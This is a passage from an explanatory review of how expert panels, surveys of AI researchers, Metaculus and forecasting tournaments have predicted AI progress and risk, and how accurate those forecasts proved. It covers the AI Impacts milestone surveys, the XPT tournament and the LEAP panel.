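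The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise about track records, is that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The tests in the table show only that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same set. Seed questions about events similar to losing control of AI would require past cases of such events, and if there were enough of those, forecasters would need the experts less.

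General-knowledge questions are easy to write and can reveal people who are habitually overconfident. But someone can be well calibrated on the lengths of rivers and know nothing about AI research, so these questions are better for screening out very poor judges of uncertainty than for ranking the rest.

### Will AI progress speed up threefold?

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a small panel whether automating AI research would greatly speed up AI progress. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computation with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computation, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

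A threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. No single benchmark can compare models of very different ability, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts judging the models' economic value. This definition makes the question precise, but the question would take a lot of work to settle.

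The panel had ten superforecasters and eight people METR calls experts, with experience in machine-learning research or in forecasting AI. METR also asked the panel about four extreme social outcomes, such as the world's energy use halving or doubling within a year.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
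| Each of the four extreme social outcomes | above 18% | below 0.5% |

When panellists assumed that AI had succeeded on month-long projects, the gap between their forecasts of acceleration fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. METR concludes that such evidence would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, would not change the forecasts much, because many panellists already expected AI to have mastered it by 2027. Asking panellists these questions first can help people decide whether an expensive test is worth building.

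The disagreement about social outcomes remained even under the assumption that progress sped up tenfold. Some of it may come from different interpretations of the question. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied AI with human-level general abilities, while the superforecasters were divided on this. METR had worded the definition carefully and still found signs that people read it differently. IDEA's discussion step is meant to catch such differences.

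METR describes the study as a pilot and its results as only suggestive. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one changed answer can move it. On several questions, the experts' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR compared the forecasts with participants' accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions, but the headline figures are unweighted medians. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked LEAP, its regular panel, about AI-driven research.

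METR more recently estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. That estimate covers one company and uses a later baseline, so it doesn't settle the panel's question, but it makes the superforecasters' 8% look low.

### Expert panels inside AI risk models

Other researchers split a risk into factors and ask experts about each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They break down the chance of success further, by the steps of an attack. Analysts first estimate each factor without AI, using incident reports and base rates where these exist. A panel following the IDEA protocol then estimates how AI changes each factor.

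To tell the panel how capable the AI is, the researchers describe a task from a benchmark and ask the experts to suppose that it is the hardest one the system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with this system could develop a certain kind of malware. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tested this method on that one step, using the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The analysts repeat the question with harder and harder tasks to get a curve that relates benchmark performance to risk. They can use the curve for a new model without calling the experts back, until models solve nearly everything on the benchmark. Models were close to that point on Cybench by the end of 2025.

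Structured expert judgment takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a ten-factor model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. With five benchmark tasks for each factor, every expert has to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons, and reconsider them in a second round. The process takes weeks or months.

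Dividing a risk into ten factors makes each question easier, but errors can build up when the analysts multiply the answers. If the experts overestimate every factor by 1.5 times, the product is about 58 times too high. Independent errors of that size partly cancel and would typically leave the product wrong by a factor of about 3.6. Shared errors are a danger here because the same few people estimate every factor and may all misjudge how well benchmark skill carries over to real attacks. Murray and colleagues add that experts may imagine different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so the combined estimate may not describe any attack that could happen.

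To check that their expert reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all of them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and concerns risks without AI, where an expert can compare a figure with experience.

Analysts can also update the panel's estimates as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure, and recommends treating their estimates as a starting belief to update. Suppose a panel estimates that 10% of attacks succeed, with as much confidence as if it had seen 2 successes in 20 attempts. If 4 of the next 10 attacks succeed, the estimate rises to 6 out of 30, or 20%. This is the same updating as with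 a beta prior, so it corrects estimates quickly for common cyberattacks but hardly at all for events that have never happened.

Few people know both AI and a particular kind of risk well, so some researchers use language models as panellists. Murray and colleagues run a simulated Delphi study alongside the human one, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate such panels. It cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were biased upwards. Language models would be easier to score than human experts because they can answer hundreds of seed questions cheaply, but they may already have seen the answers in training.

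## What surveys of AI researchers got right and wrong

People published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive long before anyone convened expert panels on AI. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these predictions, going back to 1950. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed. But the collection covered only people who had chosen to publish a date, so it is weak evidence of what most researchers believed.

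A survey can do better by putting the same question to everyone in a defined group. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited people in AI and urged sceptics in particular to reply, because the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered. They also mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, and this may have influenced who replied.

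### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from 2016. Her team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on it would be no more likely than others to take part.

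The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had asked about something easier, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, so their earlier dates are not directly comparable. Grace's team also asked some respondents about "full automation of labour", when machines could take over every occupation. They asked about 32 narrower milestones too, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Each respondent saw only some of the questions.

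Respondents answered each timing question with three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points to get a probability for every future year, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging both require judgement calls. Published figures from the same survey can differ a lot. For example, Grace and colleagues reported a 2016 forecast of 2049 for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, while *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives that forecast as 2059.

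| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date that surveyed researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved in the six years to 2022, although OpenAI released GPT-3 in that time. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019, also gave 2060. The date then became 13 years earlier between a survey in the summer of 2022 and one in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those two surveys. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and the full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*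 ends with "sooner than we thought".

Low response rates would matter if the people who answered had different views from those who didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. In 2016, Grace's team looked up public information on 399 people who had not replied. These non-respondents had more citations on average than the respondents (4,528 against 2,741) and about two and a half more years in the field. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, so this difference probably had little effect on the forecasts.

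Forecasts differed much more by where researchers had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. The two groups responded at similar rates, so this gap did not bias the average much, but it shows how widely forecasts varied around an average like 2061.

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, as they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They tested a $50 reward on a small group and, because it raised the response rate substantially, offered it to everyone. Researchers from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the 13-year jump.

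### How the wording changes the answer

Grace's team worded every timing question in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one. Half gave the number of years until they thought the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, with 40 replacing 50 for high-level machine intelligence. In 2016, the first group's median answer was that high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the second group's median chance for the same 40 years was 30%. If the wording had not affected the answers, the second median would also have been about 50%.

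This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by wording that should make no difference. It appeared again in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, the group asked to name years for given probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the group asked to name probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

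In 2023, the two wordings gave dates 17 years apart, a larger difference than the 13-year change since the previous survey. The change is still real. Among respondents who were asked to name years, the dates in 2023 were significantly earlier than in 2022, and even the wording that produced later dates gave a shorter wait than 2022's combined figure of 37 years. Comparing surveys that use the same wording therefore seems much safer than relying on any single date.

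Forecasts for tasks and occupations were even further apart. A machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Yet in all three surveys, researchers expected every occupation to be automated more than 60 years after every task. They were inconsistent even about their own work. In 2016, they forecast high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, but their median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 years among Europeans to 124 among North Americans.

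Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for why respondents expected occupations to be automated later than tasks. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers and surgeons, and thinking through particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have predicted when employers would replace people, although they were asked to consider only whether automation was feasible.

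The questions about extinction show a similar problem. In 2023, one group of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10%, although the second event is one way for the first to happen and so cannot be more likely. The medians were the same in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

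This suggests that many respondents had no settled view and came up with an answer on the spot. AI researchers spend their time building systems, and few have a reason to keep a probability for 2056 in mind. An average of such answers can still be informative, but we can't tell whether it is from the answers alone. The narrower milestones allow a better test because the forecast dates for some of them have already passed.

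### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In February 2023, Patrick Levermore, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for the 32 milestones. The survey had defined a milestone as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Six and a half years had passed, so Levermore allowed a year for the work and calculated that the researchers had expected about 9 milestones to be feasible within five and a half years. He judged that AI systems had reached 10, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

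He then calculated a Brier score from the median answers of the respondents who had chosen the years. It was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. He recalculated the score with every date moved to see whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold.

| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
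| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

The researchers' forecasts did better than any of the altered versions, so they had judged the overall pace of progress about right. Their stated probabilities also held up fairly well. Six of the 20 milestones they had given a 10% to 49% chance had happened, as had three of the seven they had given a 50% to 89% chance.

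The researchers were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) had happened, and someone who had given every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, without distinguishing poker from mathematical research. But that forecaster would have needed to know the total in advance. Levermore's method was also slightly unfair to the researchers, because he usually rounded their probabilities down to 10% or 50%. Shuffling the dates made the score much worse, but he shuffled them only once. The 2016 survey is good evidence that researchers could foresee the general pace over six years, but weak evidence that they could rank the tasks.

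The score also depends on some disputed judgements.

- **High-school essays.** Levermore ruled that AI could not yet write a history essay that would earn high grades, partly because a teacher had marked two of ChatGPT's as below average. Others thought the milestone met, especially after Microsoft released its Bing chatbot that same month. Counting it as met raises the researchers' score to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% to everything.
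- **Python code.** Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models should not count, because the question described a system that had only a specification and a few examples of sorted lists. Levermore thought this limited what the system could see during the task, and not during training. Without this milestone, the score improves to 0.19.
- **StarCraft.** DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players of this strategy game but not the very best. Levermore first counted the milestone as met and later changed his mind.

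A single essay can move the score from 0.21 to 0.24, so the score is too fragile to support fine comparisons. Levermore also had to treat "feasible" as "publicly achieved". Several milestones, such as beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, might have been within reach of a large lab that never tried, so the forecasts for those tasks may have been better than they look.

Another limit is that Levermore used only the question wording that tends to produce earlier dates. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of composing a US top-40 song gave a median of ten years. Those asked for the chance of this happening within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Forecasts made with the second wording would probably have scored worse where AI moved faster than expected, as it did with text and code.

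### Forecasting things that had already happened

The 2022 survey repeated the 32 milestones with only minor edits to their descriptions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared both sets of forecasts with what had happened by 2023. He judged the 2016 forecasts even more favorably than Levermore did. He found that they were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and that only *Angry Birds* fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

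The researchers surveyed in 2022 did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

AI had already reached some of these milestones. In 2019, an AI called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, including a World Series of Poker champion. In 2022, researchers expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They also expected AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python code in 2025, although Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

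When a question described something AI could already do, respondents may have assumed it meant something harder. To test this explanation, Alexander looks at ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. He and two other judges agreed that ChatGPT met five milestones that no system had met during the survey. The correct forecast for these was therefore a few months, but the researchers' median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. Misreading the questions cannot explain most of that error.

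Alexander explains this with Platt's law, the joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. He suspects that researchers choose a wait that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as five to ten years for a medium-hard one, and would give the same wait in any year. If so, the 2016 forecasts looked good because AI happened to master the medium-hard tasks about six years later. By 2022 AI could already do those tasks or was months from doing them, so the same habit produced bad forecasts.

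The expected year of each milestone moved later by a median of three years between the surveys. That is halfway between no change, which would mean researchers had kept to their original dates, and six years, which would mean they had given the same wait each time. The journal version of the later paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that of 18 tasks from 2016, researchers in the later surveys moved 15 further into the future and only three closer. Over the same period, researchers brought the date for high-level machine intelligence forward by 14 years. It is difficult to see how both changes could come from one coherent picture of AI progress.

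The 2022 survey weakens the case for trusting the 2016 one. The two groups had the same qualifications and answered almost identical questions, so unless the field's judgement got much worse in six years, some of the 2016 survey's success was luck. Alexander also found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order.

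### The 2016 forecasts after ten years

The survey's ten-year forecasts reached their target date in mid-2026. Of the 32 milestones, 15 had a median of exactly ten years, probably because ten is a round number. Levermore judged that AI had reached six of those 15 by February 2023, more than three years early. A seventh milestone was for a two-legged robot to outrun the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets. According to press reports, a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes 26 seconds. At that average pace, it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has. If medians are accurate, about half of the events should have happened by their forecast date, so seven or more out of 15 is a respectable result.

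The shorter and longer forecasts did less well. The table gives the median wait from the researchers who chose the years. (Combining both wordings changes some of these figures, for example from 35 to about 34 years for the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.)

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Games** | | |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years (2019) | On time, in 2019 |
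| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 4 years (2020) | Late: not met by early 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 5 years (2021) | Late: not met by early 2023 |
| **Physical tasks** | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 years (late 2021) | Late: not met by early 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 10 years (2026) | About on time, in 2026 |
| **Language and code** | | |
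| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 years (2023) | About on time, in 2023 |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 10 years (2026) | 5 years early, in 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 10 years (2026) | 4 years early, in 2022 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 years (2046) | Not yet due |
| **Mathematics** | | |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 years (2051) | About 26 years early, in 2025 |
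| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 years (2066) | About 40 years early, in 2026 |

Researchers were too optimistic about several games and about laundry, somewhat too pessimistic about language and code, and far too pessimistic about mathematics. In 2016, the median researcher gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition by 2031. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, well above the best human entrant.

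The theorem milestone is a little less clear-cut. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, but the question also required them to come up with the theorems themselves and to do all this routinely. Even if that takes some more years, the forecast of 2066 was decades too late.

By 2022, researchers had corrected some of this. They expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 2027, only two years later than it did, and had moved their forecast for an AI-written bestselling novel from 2046 to 2032. But in October 2023, with GPT-4 already available, they still expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals. AI systems were proving results of that standard within about three years.

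One reason for the pattern is that the milestones were not independent. Language models improved at essays, code, question answering and eventually mathematics through the same general advances, so a researcher who underestimated language models was wrong about many tasks at once. Games and household robots each needed separate work, and labs had less reason to do it. Researchers in 2016 also seem to have judged difficulty by how hard a task is for people. Few people can do research mathematics and nearly everyone can fold a shirt, but this is a poor guide to which task machines will learn first.

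Researchers made their largest errors on tasks they thought were decades away. They also thought high-level machine intelligence was decades away, but these errors don't show that it will arrive decades before 2061, because the survey defines it as doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Its date therefore depends on the slowest tasks. Some of those are physical, and researchers had been too optimistic about laundry. The record in mathematics is a strong reason to expect machines to do intellectual work sooner than the 2016 survey implied, but a much weaker reason to change the date for machines that can do everything.

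## Metaculus and forecasting tournaments on AI questions

Forecasting platforms and tournaments score participants' predictions, and some pay prizes, so participants have a reason to think carefully and outsiders can check how well they did. AI Impacts did not score researchers individually or reward them for accurate dates.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus combines the forecasts on each question into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose three people forecast 20%, 40% and 70%, in that order, and the site weights their forecasts 1, 2 and 4. The ordinary median is 40%, but the weighted median is 70%, because the latest forecast carries more than half of the total weight. This keeps the Community Prediction up to date even if early forecasters never revise their forecasts.

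When Metaculus assessed its own record in 2023, it also had a Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better past accuracy and then extremised the result, moving it away from 50%. The argument for extremising is that forecasters who agree may have relied on different evidence, so their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them has. One common method is to raise the odds to a power. A crowd at 70% has odds of 7 to 3, and raising those odds to the power 1.5 gives about 3.6 to 1, or 78%. Extremising makes forecasts more accurate when the crowd is underconfident, but less accurate when it is already overconfident.

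### Metaculus's record on AI

The 2023 assessment was partly a reply to a claim that the crowd's performance on AI questions was "near chance". That claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237 for a small subset of the questions. Metaculus instead scored all its resolved AI questions, 64 with a yes-or-no answer and 88 about a quantity or a date. About 2,000 people had forecast on the yes-or-no questions and 1,100 on the others. Each score is an average over the time a question was open, so a forecast that stood for two-thirds of that time counts for two-thirds of the score.

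| Type of question | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 numerical questions (continuous ranked probability score) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

Lower is better in both rows. The baseline forecast is 50% for yes-or-no questions and a probability spread evenly over the allowed range for numerical questions.

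A Brier score of 0.207 is hard to interpret, because even excellent forecasters score badly on questions with close to even odds. Metaculus simulated a crowd whose probabilities for the 64 questions were exactly right, and by chance it still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real crowd may have been well calibrated, but 64 questions are too few to tell. Always answering 50% is also an easy baseline to beat. As with the 2016 survey's milestones, a forecaster who knew only how many of the events would happen might have come close to the crowd's score.

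The numerical questions are better evidence of skill. When Metaculus resampled them to see how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the baseline in fewer than 1 in 1,000 resamples. But this baseline ignores the current value of the quantity being forecast, and Metaculus did not compare its crowd with a trend line. The extremised forecast did slightly worse than the plain one on these questions. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the analysts, found that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, and that extremising increased this overconfidence.

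Planners need forecasts well before the answer is known. Metaculus's records from the same period show what the two forecasts were at different times before each yes-or-no AI question resolved.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| One month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| Six months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
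| One year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

A year ahead, the community's forecasts on AI questions did no better than always answering 50%, while its forecasts on all subjects scored 0.145. The performance-weighted forecast did far better than the community on AI questions, but both results rest on only 13 questions. With so few, giving 90% to a single event that doesn't happen adds 0.06 to the community's average score. Many questions are not open for a whole year, so the rows cover different sets of questions and don't show how any one forecast improved over time.

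### Forecasts of benchmarks and other measures

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and participants competed for prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. One way to test for bias is to check where each true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd was unbiased, about a tenth of the true values should fall in the lowest tenth of its distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on.

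Across all 69 questions, the true values were spread about as evenly as they should be, but only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of publications. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that error was small enough to be due to chance.

The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than the underestimates. The computing questions relied on a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines. Benchmarks measure AI abilities more directly, although a system can score well without being used for anything.

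The crowd's accuracy in this tournament was modest. On a form of the log score where higher is better and an even spread of probability gets zero, its forecasts averaged 0.70 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread, which is better than it sounds, because even someone who knows the exact odds for the total of two dice beats an even spread only when the total is between 5 and 9, or two times in three. Many of the AI questions also closed more than a year before their answers were due, which is unusual for Metaculus. Having more forecasters did not improve accuracy, perhaps because every question already had at least 25.

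In another commissioned forecast, forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to predict scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. Hypermind's forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped create MATH, was surprised that they expected such fast progress. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, so progress that the forecasters had expected to take about four years took less than one.

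Two of the four results for 2022 fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, and in both cases language models scored higher than expected. The second of these results was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Progress on a test of image recognition under deliberate interference was slower than expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller errors in the AI Digest survey, where the median was clearly too low on only one benchmark, Cybench.

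### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. It ran from June to October. Minerva's result appeared during the tournament, so participants could take it into account. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

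| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Similar advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are closer to one surprise than four. If the questions were independent, the experts' forecasts would make the four outcomes together about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' forecasts did.

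Forecasters have overestimated progress in some technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million. Cheap hydrogen and carbon capture require companies to build expensive plants, whereas a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training one model. That may explain why forecasters overestimated progress in these technologies but underestimated it on AI benchmarks.

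The experts were further off than the superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture, which probably helps explain why the two groups had nearly identical accuracy overall. The gap in accuracy between the institute's best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the difference between an average performer and one in the bottom 3%.

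The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the medians did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and there is only weak evidence that they beat one that predicted no change. Combining forecasts can't remove an error that most people share, such as expecting language models to improve slowly. The trend algorithm did well partly because many of the quantities in the tournament changed slowly. It would have no trend to extend for a question such as whether AI will cause human extinction.

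The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. This is disappointing for anyone who wants to settle the dispute about AI risk by track record, but the test was weak because most of the 38 questions did not concern AI, and a participant could do well on many of them by predicting little change, which reveals little about how likely a disaster is.

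More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute can repeat the comparison with forecasts made eight years ahead.

### AI's biological abilities

In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found another underestimate when it asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about AI and pandemics. Participants estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert estimated 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments.

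Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level on a test in their own field no earlier than 2030, but it did so in early 2025. By their own estimates, the danger had already grown fivefold.

The fivefold increase is much harder to check than the date, because at 1.5% a year there is an even chance that 46 years will pass without such an epidemic. The experts may also have imagined that a system able to pass the test would have other abilities that the first systems to pass it lacked. METR's panellists may have made a similar assumption when they forecast what faster AI progress would do to society. An expert who learns that AI passed the test years early could reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it looked, and lower the 1.5% estimate.

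### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. This can show how forecasters change their minds, which a single tournament can't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered in whole or in part. The experts come from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations. The institute looked for people who had written highly cited papers, contributed to leading AI models or worked at prominent think tanks.

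Each survey has five or six questions. When a question asks for a number, panellists give a median and the values they think the answer has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. They see background information and past values, and explain their answers in writing. Experts get about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83. Both can also win prizes for accuracy, which the institute measures with proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

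Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the original invitees. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, which hardly changes the results. This can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how interested people already were in forecasting.

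| Quantity | Starting value | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours that people do with help from generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
| US adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | 20% |
| Yearly private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion |

The starting value for work hours, 4.1%, is a later estimate than the one panellists saw, which was 2% and came from an earlier version of the same research. Their forecast of 18% was therefore nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the revised one. They might have given a higher forecast if they had seen 4.1%.

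The public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions. For example, it forecast 10% of work hours and 12% of ride-hailing trips. Differences between the four kinds of expert were small. Of 408 comparisons between two groups of experts on the same question, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were no more sceptical than people in the AI industry. However, each group had fewer than 120 people, so only large differences would show up clearly.

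Murphy and colleagues also measure how much of the uncertainty lies within each expert's forecast and how much comes from disagreement between experts. The total variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their central estimates. Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of their own variances is 25 and the variance between their central estimates is 100, so disagreement makes up 100/125, or 80%, of the total. In the real data, disagreement accounted for 51%. A single expert's forecast will therefore reflect only about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert is honest about their own doubts.

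### How the panel's forecasts changed

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey, about how important AI will have been by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

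| Average level expected by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

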